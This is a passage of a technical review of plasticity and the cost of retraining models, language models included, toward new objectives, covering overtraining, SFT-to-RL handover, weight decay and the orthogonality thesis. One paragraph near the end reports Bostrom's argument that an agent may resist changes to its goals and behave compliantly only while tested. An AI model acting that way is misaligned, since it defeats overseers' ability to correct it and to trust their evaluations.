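Immediately after the first cycle, the two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese, while a model with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. Larger models also improved more before they started to get worse. The probe score improved by about 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the one with 314 million.

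These effects are small. The language a model had trained on just before the probe could change its score by about 2%. A developer choosing between two checkpoints would probably not notice a difference of half a percent.

Three of the models also trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. They all eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, again later in larger models, but the decline seemed slower than when the languages alternated. The 27-million model returned to the level of its first probe after 475 billion tokens on the mixture, compared with 320 billion on alternating languages.

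The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain these losses. This is a good reason to treat them as a different problem from catastrophic overtraining, even though both get worse with long training.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) had earlier found a related decline in ordinary pretraining. As pretraining continued, models drew on a steadily narrower range of the knowledge stored in their weights, and later checkpoints were worse at acquiring and retaining new knowledge. Both abilities improved when the researchers increased the activity of the unused knowledge stores. This is evidence that the narrowing contributes to the decline, although other changes late in pretraining may contribute too.

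### How far the scaling law reaches

To predict when learning ability starts to fall, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points of their eight models:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, not counting the embedding table, and T is the number of tasks before the turn. Each task has 5 billion tokens. The formula fits the measured points loosely:

| Weights (millions) | Measured turn (tasks) | Formula (tasks) |
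|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 0.000013 gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion weights and about 540 trillion for 1 trillion weights. Because the exponent is below 1, a model ten times as large reaches its turning point after 6.7 times as many tokens, which is fewer tokens per weight.

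The last figure is for a model some 3,000 times larger than the largest one the researchers fitted, so it is very uncertain. If the exponent is one standard error lower or higher, and the line still passes through the middle of the data, the estimate for 1 trillion weights ranges from about 190 to 1,500 trillion tokens. The choice of formula matters even more. The researchers also fitted a straight line, in which each added weight delays the turn by the same amount, and a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size does. Their fitted values imply these turning points, in trillions of tokens:

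| Weights | Power law | Straight line | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 billion | 9 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 540 | 1,800 | 1.6 |

The power law was best at predicting the result for a model left out of the fit, with a typical error of 18 tasks, compared with 25 for the logarithmic curve and 31 for the straight line. But all these tests used models below 315 million weights, where the formulas' predictions differ much less than at larger sizes.

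Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predictions agree with the overtraining results, in which the 1-billion-weight model declined after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-weight model had not declined by 3 trillion. This agreement is only weak evidence for the predictions, because the lack of a decline in the larger model would also fit a straight line, and the two studies measured different things with different learning rate schedules.

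Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the formula, the turn for a model of that size comes at about 10 trillion tokens, so Llama-3-8B may have passed it. But changing the exponent by one standard error gives a range of about 6 to 17 trillion, so the model may not have reached the turn.

A model past its turn may still learn a new objective better than it did early in pretraining. In the cycling experiment, the 27-million-parameter model's ability to learn Vietnamese began to decline after 80 billion tokens but didn't fall back to the level of its first probe until 320 billion. A developer with a finished model has to weigh any gain in learning the new objective from an earlier checkpoint against that checkpoint's weaker general abilities.

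### Symptoms in transformers

Language models are transformers, which alternate two types of layers. Attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and feedforward layers contain units like those in simpler networks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked both types for the usual warning signs of lost learning ability, but none tracked it reliably.

Weights grew in most of the models, but the timing of that growth doesn't explain the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million model, the average size of the weights rose during the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million model, which started to get worse in the eighth cycle, the weights shrank steadily from then until the twentieth.

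Dormant units were concentrated in single layers. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model were dormant, as were nearly 80% in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model, using the dormancy score from Sokar's team with a threshold of 0.01. Averaging over the whole network would make the problem look much milder. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three, but it kept getting worse after the fifth cycle with no increase in dormant units.

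The researchers also measured how widely attention was spread. An attention layer has several heads, and each head gives every available token a share p of its attention. The shares add up to 1, and the entropy of a head is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₛ ln pₛ)

Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the attention, and highest if all tokens get equal shares. The highest possible average in these tests was 6.92. The researchers called a head collapsed if its entropy was below a tenth of that, about the entropy of an even split between two tokens, and lazy if its entropy was above nine tenths of it, about the entropy of an even split among 500 tokens. A lazy head mostly averages over the text and provides little specific information.

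During training, the share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million model and fell in the 106-million model. Lazy heads became more common before the loss of plasticity in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model. One layer of the 53-million model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered. A developer could use these measurements to find layers that have stopped contributing much, but would still need a probe to tell whether the model has become worse at learning.

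### Weight decay during pretraining

Developers can also try to keep a model adaptable by using stronger weight decay in pretraining. After each gradient step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. Many developers set weight decay to 0.1. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the same value, and their models still lost plasticity.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different settings and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Most models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline for using computation efficiently, and one group trained on 140. The settings that gave the lowest pretraining loss were often not the ones that gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks:

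| Model | Tokens per weight | Best setting for pretraining loss | Best setting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the weight decay that gave the best model after fine-tuning was above 0.1. In four of the five groups, it was also higher than the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so choosing by pretraining loss would have produced a worse final model. But a weight decay of 10 was too high and made pretraining much worse.

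The advantage of stronger weight decay held when the researchers varied the learning rate in both phases and the batch size in fine-tuning. It also held on a safety task, in which they trained models to give less harmful answers and used another model to rate the harm. Training a model to be less harmful is closer to a change of objective than training it to solve mathematics problems.

Han and colleagues define plasticity as performance after fine-tuning, so their results don't separate a better ability to learn from a better starting point. They also didn't test models near the 2,500 tokens per weight at which OLMo-1B began to decline. The best weight decay setting was lower for the longer-trained group, and they expect it may fall further with more training. It is therefore unclear how much a stronger weight decay would help heavily pretrained models, where fragility matters most.

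## Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in language models

Catastrophic overtraining comes from too much pretraining. A similar problem can arise in post-training, where a model usually learns to imitate examples and then learns from rewards. Several teams have found that too much imitation training makes the reward stage less effective.

### From imitation to reward

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward.

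GRPO, a common method for the reward stage, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and two of eight answers are right. The average is −0.5, so the right answers score 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

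Moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning is a mild change of objective, because the prompts can stay the same while the standard for a good answer changes. The fine-tuning loss penalizes every departure from the example's wording, which no longer matters when the reward is for correct results.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as common practice when a reliable reward is available. Fine-tuning is essential when the model can't yet produce enough successful answers for the reward to reinforce. *T1* (2026) reports typical results for a command-line agent. The base model completed 43.8% of the test tasks, the fine-tuned model 49.4%, and the model at its peak during reinforcement learning 64.0%.

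### Too much imitation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 100,000 mathematics examples. They saved one checkpoint after 2 epochs (passes through the data) and another after 32, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both.

Before reinforcement learning, the two checkpoints performed almost equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The 32-epoch model solved 15.8% in one attempt and the 2-epoch model 15.2%. But the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities was 0.024 after 32 epochs, compared with 0.184 after 2. If the model were always choosing between two tokens, and the entropies are in natural logarithms, it would pick the less likely token about 0.36% of the time after 32 epochs and 4.5% of the time after 2. At those rates, about 30% of the 32-epoch model's 100-token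 answers would include at least one less likely token, compared with 99% of the 2-epoch model's.

Several attempts therefore helped the over-trained model less. With repeated attempts, it solved 27.0% of the problems, compared with 30.5% for the 2-epoch model.

Lost variety matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. For example, two models might each solve 15% of problems in one attempt. If the first has a 15% chance on every problem, about 73% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. If the second always solves the same 15% of problems and always fails the rest, none of its groups do. GRPO therefore gets a training signal from most of the first model's groups and none of the second's, although the models are equally accurate. Real models fall between these extremes.

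Reinforcement learning raised the 2-epoch model's average score across mathematics and unfamiliar tasks from 9.1 to 17.0, and the 32-epoch model's from 10.0 to 14.9. The over-trained 32-epoch model had larger gradients throughout, but its weights moved less. The optimizer may explain part of this, since a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large step under AdamW, and gradients that point in different directions from batch to batch mostly cancel.

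The over-trained model meets the definition of lost plasticity, since a later checkpoint learned less than an earlier one from the same training. Because of the exploration confounder, though, the experiment doesn't show whether its weights had become hard to change or its answers had become too uniform to learn from. Training both checkpoints on new worked examples would help separate these explanations, as imitation doesn't depend on what the model samples.

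The setup also exaggerates the problem. The researchers deliberately used no weight decay or learning rate schedule on the mathematics examples, and they made 32 passes through them, which is more than most developers would make.

### Averaging with the base model

Liu and colleagues repaired the over-trained model in two steps and called the method Rejuvenation. They first averaged its weights with those of the base model, the version from before fine-tuning:

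repaired weight = α × over-trained weight + (1 − α) × base weight

With α at 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning had moved from 0.2 to 1.0 returns to 0.6. This halves every change that fine-tuning made.

They then looked for the neurons (units) most responsible for the over-confidence:

1. They ran the base model and the over-trained model on the same answers and found the tokens where the entropy of their predictions differed most. These were mainly logical connectives, not calculations.
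2. At each of these tokens, they estimated how much each neuron raised the score of the predicted token.
3. They returned the top 1% of neurons for each token to their base values.

Returning neurons to their base-model values keeps what they learned in pretraining, which a reset to random weights would erase. The researchers use approximate estimates of each neuron's influence to rank neurons, not to give a full causal account.

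The mathematics model's scores after reinforcement learning were:

| Starting point | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with the base model | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged and neurons reset | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging. The neuron reset added half a point, which could be chance, since the paper gives no error bars. Resetting 4% of neurons per token instead of 1% lowered the average to 15.6.

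The researchers also report that the repaired model gained 12.1 points from reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 for the 2-epoch model. This gain overstates the benefit of the repair, because the repair had first cut the model's score from 10.0 to 5.4. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and the repaired model finished only slightly ahead.

The results on unfamiliar tasks are weak evidence of better generalization. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA and ARC and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which are all multiple-choice tests. The repaired model scored 12.9%, 26.2% and 6.9% respectively. Differences at this level may mostly reflect how often a model gave its answer in a form the grading software could read.

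For agent tasks, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle customer requests by calling software tools. On retail tasks, the moderately trained model scored 78.3 after reinforcement learning, the repaired one 77.0 and the over-trained one 70.3. On airline tasks, the over-trained model scored highest at 19.9, followed by the repaired model at 17.5 and the moderately trained one at 16.1. Liu and colleagues write that the repaired model matched or beat the moderately trained one on both, but their figures show this only for airline tasks. On the unfamiliar tests, the three models averaged between 59.9 and 60.5.

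The repair therefore restores an over-trained model to about the level of an earlier checkpoint. It is useful if the developer did not keep such a checkpoint but still has the base model.

### Other evidence on the handover

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found across hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights that supervised fine-tuning can improve a model's scores before reinforcement learning but worsen them afterward. Fine-tuning for 8 epochs gave better scores before reinforcement learning than fine-tuning for 2, but visibly worse scores after it. With Qwen3-4B, more fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning and lowered the final one. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it.

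Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on examples held out of fine-tuning, which rises as a model overfits. The other is the chance that at least one of many attempts solves a problem, which shows how often reinforcement learning can find a correct answer to reward. Measuring either takes much less compute than a full run of reinforcement learning.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the imitation examples may differ greatly from the answers the model itself produces and later learns from during reinforcement learning. Reweighting the imitation loss to correct this mismatch raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by up to 30 percentage points on one competition test. This correction could help even if the model's weights had not become hard to change.

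### When reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's variety. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and measured how many test problems they could solve in one attempt and in many. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the percentages for 1 attempt and for 256 attempts were:

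| Model | Base model | Standard reinforcement learning | The researchers' remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |

Standard reinforcement learning made all three models much better at solving a problem in one attempt, but the two Qwen models could solve fewer problems in 256 attempts than before.

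Nguyen and colleagues trace this to interference between problems. When training rewards an answer to one problem, it also changes the probability of a correct answer y′ to another:

change in ln p(y′) ≈ η × K × A

Here η is the learning rate, A is how much better the rewarded answer did than expected, and K is the overlap between the two answers' gradients. If K is negative, learning one problem makes the other harder. A change of −0.05 in log p(y′) lowers p(y′) by about 5%, and 20 such changes lower it to 37% of its original value.

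Most of the rewards often come from problems the model already solves, so these problems dominate the updates. A correct answer that the model rarely samples receives little reinforcement, and interference can make it rarer still, until the model stops producing it.

The Qwen models, for example, could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code, although code had been more accurate on Minerva.

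The researchers' remedy was to train only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and to add a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. This recovered much of the lost coverage, and the 7-billion-weight model ended above its starting level.

By the definitions used here, this narrowing is mainly forgetting, since the models lost solutions they used to find. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the models had become worse at learning a new task, but the narrowing could still raise the retargeting cost. If a new reward favours code and the model no longer writes any, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and the developer would first have to supply examples. They did find that each update increasingly disturbed the model's answers to unrelated problems, which resembles a symptom of lost plasticity.

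Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning itself causes the narrowing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights and applied different kinds of post-training to its checkpoints. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both the share of grade-school problems solved in one attempt and the share solved within 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt share but lowered the 32-attempt share. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

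The two studies are hard to compare. Bansal's team stopped at 32 attempts on easy problems with a weak model, which had a lot of room to improve. Nguyen's models were already specialized in mathematics or fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the losses were clearest at 256 attempts or more. *F-GRPO* (2026) also treats the question as open.

### Very long reinforcement learning runs

If reinforcement learning steadily used up a model's ability to learn, long runs should stall. Some do, but the causes vary.

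*JustRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 4,000 steps. Its reward rose smoothly, and its entropy showed no lasting decline. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to plateau because its learning rate had fallen. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy by a lenient standard rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Other runs fail more severely. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion weights learned to write code that passed tests, but their accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then collapsed, repeatedly, over ten consecutive rounds of training. Accuracy rose again in later rounds, which suggests that the models could still learn and that instability is a likelier cause than a permanent loss of plasticity. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that a research agent stopped improving late in training.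 Progress resumed after the researchers returned to a checkpoint from before the collapse and strengthened the bonus for varied actions. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

These studies measure progress on the task the model was already learning. None of them gives a long-trained model a new task and compares it with an earlier checkpoint.

### Does reward training change later learning?

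Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, measured later learning directly, on a much smaller scale. Pairs of Qwen3-0.6B copies played a game in which each copy chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair earned rewards mainly for choosing B and then A. The other received the same sequence of rewards regardless of its choices. After 64 updates, both copies trained on a new version of the game with a fresh optimizer.

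In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster than its twin, whose rewards had not. These copies also learned faster than copies that had received no reward training, while the twins learned about as fast as those untrained on rewards. Reward training therefore improved later learning when the rewards depended on the answers and otherwise did little harm. In a second experiment, Schulz gave both copies identical answers to train on, and the advantage remained in all 16 pairs.

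This difference did not show up in test scores. On two of the four new targets, the copies with meaningful rewards started with lower scores than their twins but learned faster, so a developer who picked the higher-scoring model would have picked the slower learner.

The target closest to a reversed objective was the sequence A then B. Every copy had already practised that sequence in another game, but the advantage on this target was only 0.61 points across eight independently trained starting models, with an interval that included zero. Schulz used toy tasks and trained only part of each model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about a model after months of reinforcement learning.

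No developer appears to have published plasticity measurements for a frontier model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) comes closest. Meta found that too much supervised fine-tuning could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning and lower accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of the fine-tuning data for one model, all of it rated easy by other models, and 95% for a model with nearly 2 trillion weights. Meta gives no figures for how well either model learned with more or less of this data, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

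## Estimating the cost of giving a trained system a new objective

The retargeting cost of a trained system consists of the further training it needs to reach a set level on the new objective and any loss of its other abilities during that training. A developer can measure the training in steps, tokens or hours of computation, and the loss in points on tests of the old abilities.

The chosen level matters because learning curves can cross. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to decline a certain type of request. One checkpoint declines 80% of these requests after 5 units of training and 95% after 40. Another needs 8 units to reach 80% but only 24 to reach 95%. The first checkpoint takes less training to retarget than the second if the developer accepts 80%, but more if the developer requires 95%.

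### Choosing the baseline

Suppose reaching the level takes 100 units of training from random weights, 20 from an early checkpoint and 24 from a late one. The late checkpoint needs 20% more training than the early one, so the training between them made this objective harder to learn. But the late checkpoint still needs 76% less training than a network starting from random weights.

Researchers could disagree about whether this system has lost plasticity. Juliani and Ash compare an agent that learned something else first with one trained only on the new task, and the late checkpoint shows no loss of plasticity by that standard. It does show a loss by the standard of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who compare each model with its own first probe.

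Missing abilities can reverse the ranking of the two checkpoints. Suppose the early checkpoint lacks abilities that the late one has, and teaching it those abilities takes 15 units, which raises its total from 20 to 35. The late checkpoint forgets a little during retargeting, and restoring what it forgot takes 3 units, which raises its total from 24 to 27. Adding these figures makes sense only if more training can bring the abilities back. If the developer no longer has the data, the loss has to be reported separately.

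*Exploring CausalWorld* (2024), a study of simulated robots that push blocks, used three measures from earlier work on transfer: jump start (performance at the beginning), time to threshold (the training needed to reach a set level), and asymptotic performance (the level reached in the end). The study reports that transferring a whole pretrained network gave a jump start and faster learning on two tasks. In another case, the network also had a jump start, but its performance then fluctuated and ended up much worse than that of a network trained from scratch. A developer who stopped after the first few steps would have concluded that pretraining helped in that case.

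### What changed in each experiment

Many experiments on plasticity keep the objective fixed. The simulated ant was rewarded by the same formula as the friction of the floor changed, and the multilingual models were trained to predict the next token in every language. Both experiments tested whether a network could learn new material under an old objective, so they are only indirect evidence about learning new objectives.

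| What changed | Examples | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New languages; rearranged pixels | The loss |
| Labels | Shuffled labels on familiar pictures | The pictures |
| Environment | The ant's friction | The reward formula |
| Environment and reward together | A sequence of Atari games | The network |
| Type of training signal | Imitation followed by reinforcement learning | Possibly the prompts |
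| Reward alone | One robot body with several tasks | The body and its physics |

Some studies change the environment gradually. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) lets the environment's dynamics drift along a path such as a noisy wave. Others change nearly everything at once. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, a single PPO agent controlled four simulated robots in turn, each for a million steps, and went through the sequence three times. Each switch changes both the body and the reward, so a drop in the agent's score can't be traced to one or the other.

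Lyle and colleagues noted in 2023 that networks lose plasticity most reliably when the relationship between inputs and targets changes and they have to overwrite their old predictions. A new reward also forces a network to overwrite old predictions, so experiments with shuffled labels are a better guide to how hard a new objective is to learn than experiments with new images. They probably overestimate the difficulty, though, because random labels share no structure with the old ones, whereas a robot that has to run backwards can still use what it learned about balance.

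### Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers have rarely changed only the reward. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) has a useful design for doing so because it tests a changed reward with fixed dynamics, changed dynamics with a fixed reward, and a change in both. It compares each case with networks trained from scratch on the same number of samples.

The clearest negative result comes from *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023), which moved a trained policy for a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, to four new tasks. Three had different dynamics, and the fourth had a negative reward. Fine-tuning the old policy on the negative reward did worse than learning from scratch. It also did worse on two of the three tasks with changed dynamics, so the difficulty wasn't unique to the reward change. The paper's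 own method, which uses the old policy as a source of guidance and keeps updating it with new data, did about as well as learning from scratch on the negative reward, so neither way of reusing the earlier training helped on that task.

Results are more favourable on a benchmark for agents that first train without a task reward. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) initially gave agents only an intrinsic reward, such as a bonus for reaching situations whose outcomes they predicted badly. They then gave each agent a task reward for 100,000 steps, such as one for making a simulated walker stand, walk, flip or run. Only the reward changed between the two phases, not the body or physics. None of the eight methods they tried solved the benchmark, but *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance on the version in which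 agents learn from images.

A suitably trained agent can adapt to a new reward with little further training. But the intrinsic rewards in this benchmark push agents toward varied behaviour, and an agent that has spent the same time perfecting one gait might adapt much less easily.

The 2022 paper also reports that the critic did not transfer easily from the intrinsic reward to new tasks. The earlier example of an agent that earns 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a correct value of 100, shows why an old critic can be a burden. The developer now changes the reward to −1 at every step, whatever the agent does, and the correct value becomes −100. The critic's first new target is

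−1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98

The target is only slightly below the old prediction because it is computed mostly from that prediction. Even if the critic fits every target perfectly before computing the next, its prediction after n rounds is −100 + 200 × 0.99ⁿ. The prediction therefore takes 69 rounds to fall to zero, which is about where a fresh critic starts.

A pretrained critic can be of little use even when the reward stays the same. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) started agents with the same pretrained policy but gave some a critic pretrained on stored data and others a random one. Across six tasks, the pretrained critic gave little or no lasting benefit, and in several it slowed learning. A developer can therefore often keep the policy and replace the critic, which removes one source of retargeting cost without erasing the agent's skills.

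The form of the reward also affects how easily a system learns a new objective. *DrS* (2024), a study of robot tasks with several stages, fine-tuned one policy on new tasks under three rewards. The policy improved quickly at first under all three. Later results varied widely from run to run with a semi-sparse reward, which gave the agent little feedback, and were best with a reward learned by the paper's method. Comparisons of checkpoints have to use the same reward, because one that gives little feedback can make an adaptable system look hard to retarget.

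### The cost depends on both the old and the new objective

The difficulty of retraining a system can depend heavily on the new objective. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated robot-arm tasks in *Reset & Distill*. SAC and PPO agents trained from scratch learned to push an object past a wall almost perfectly in 3 million steps. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at the pushing task, even though fine-tuning could change every weight. The same agents then did much better on a third task, closing a window.

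If the sweeping task had simply reduced the networks' general ability to learn, the third task should have been hard as well. During the pushing task, the networks showed only some of the usual signs of lost plasticity. They had many dormant units and a low feature rank, but their weights kept changing and their loss surface kept many directions of curvature. Four remedies for lost plasticity, including ReDo and CReLU, left the success rate far below that of a fresh agent.

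Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments on pairs of tasks, covering 39 pairings of task groups with two algorithms and ten runs each. They took the success rate of an agent that had first learned another task and subtracted that of an agent trained from scratch. Learning another task first generally harmed PPO more than SAC. With SAC, tasks that involved moving a plate rarely harmed later tasks or became harder to learn after others, while sweeping tasks did both. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn after others.

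The researchers call this negative transfer and distinguish it from loss of plasticity. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but a developer who needs the robot to push faces the same difficulty either way. The experiments changed the objects as well as the reward, so if the unfamiliar objects caused part of the failure, the results overstate the effect of changing the reward alone.

One way to avoid loss of plasticity is to train a freshly initialized agent on each new task. A second network then learns to imitate both the new agent and stored examples of how earlier agents acted, which limits forgetting. This method doesn't reduce the training each new task needs, because every new agent starts from random weights.

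### Millidge's argument

In the blog post *orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge gives a general reason to expect retargeting to be costly. He starts from an idealized agent with three separate parts: a world model that predicts what actions will lead to, a reward function that rates the results, and a planner that searches for the best plan. A developer could give this agent a new objective just by replacing its reward function. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such division, since they learn directly which actions lead to high reward. A policy that is ideal for one reward function may do very badly under another.

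A warehouse robot shows the trade-off. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 locations, each next to at most four others:

- A robot that always goes to the loading dock can store one move per location, or 1,000 entries. Each decision takes a single lookup, but if the dock moves, most of the entries may be wrong.
- A robot with a map stores up to 4,000 links. It needs only one new entry when the dock moves, but it may have to search all 1,000 locations to plan a route.
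- A robot that stores the best move from every location to every destination needs a million entries. It never has to search or relearn.

Neural networks don't store entries separately, so the numbers would differ, but developers would face the same choice. They prefer the first type when they need only one goal, because it decides quickly and has to learn only what is relevant to its reward. Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a range of designs and takes a lot of resources.

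Acquiring the knowledge a new objective requires is a separate cost from loss of plasticity. A robot that has only driven to the dock may not know what is in the far aisles. Even if its network learns as well as a newly initialized one, the robot has to learn this before it can pursue a goal there.

The argument that a trained system would need a lot of further training to learn a new objective is weaker for pretrained language models. They have learned from text by people with many different aims, so they already have much of the knowledge that a new objective would require. The argument applies more strongly to what a model learns afterward from a long run of reinforcement learning on one reward.

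Developers can also prepare for a new objective in advance. One method, successor features, breaks the reward into features, such as distance covered and energy used, and trains the critic to predict the future total of each. If a policy will cover 100 metres and use 40 units of energy, and the reward is 1 per metre minus 0.5 per unit of energy, its value is 100 − 20 = 80. If the reward per metre changes to −1 and the energy penalty stays the same, the value becomes −100 − 20 = −120, with no retraining. This only rates the old policy under the new reward, so the agent still has to find a better one. The features must also include whatever the new reward depends on.

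### How this differs from the orthogonality thesis

The title of Millidge's post refers to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at finding means to ends, could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A highly intelligent agent might, for example, care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal.

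The orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how much training it takes to change an agent's goal. Two agents with opposite goals can both be possible even if turning one into the other would take as much training as starting from scratch. One commenter on Millidge's post likewise objected that the thesis only requires some possible agent for each goal. Another replied that people often use it to argue that a weak system with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes more intelligent, and that this argument becomes doubtful if goals and abilities are tied together. The first commenter answered that the worry remains even if goals shift a little along the way, because most small shifts would lead away from human values.

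Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, also has a strong form, in which an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. This is still a claim about which agents can exist. The entry allows that some designs suit some goals better than others. For example, it describes a theoretical agent that can only care about its own inputs, such as a reward signal.

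Bostrom also describes an obstacle to retargeting unrelated to plasticity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent others from changing them. A system that acted on this reason might behave as its trainers wanted while they were testing it. Its measured retargeting cost would then be low, even though its goal hadn't changed.

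### Do larger and longer-trained language models resist new objectives?

In language models, the cost of learning a new objective seems to depend on the direction of the change. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They split three fine-tuning datasets into thirds and saved a checkpoint after training on each third. They then trained earlier checkpoints to reproduce the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

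Training backward, on an earlier checkpoint's answers, gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, across three models. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 30% (0.2268 against 0.3229). This evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests, because the two directions used different answers as training data, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may be easier to predict.

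A second experiment comes closer to measuring retargeting. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training and ended lower. The same happened when the researchers taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The decline was steep at first, then slowed.

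They repeated the test with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and with TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The larger models changed more readily under a small amount of new data, so these results are not evidence that large, heavily trained models are hard to retarget. If safety training had entrenched the safe behaviour, the models with the most safety training should have changed the slowest. The results instead suggest that a new objective takes little training if it moves the model back toward what it learned in pretraining, and perhaps more if it moves the model away. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative test of whether the effect grows with model size to future work, so the trend over three sizes is preliminary.

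Their theory treats training as data compression and gives a rule like that for two springs joined end to end:

size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

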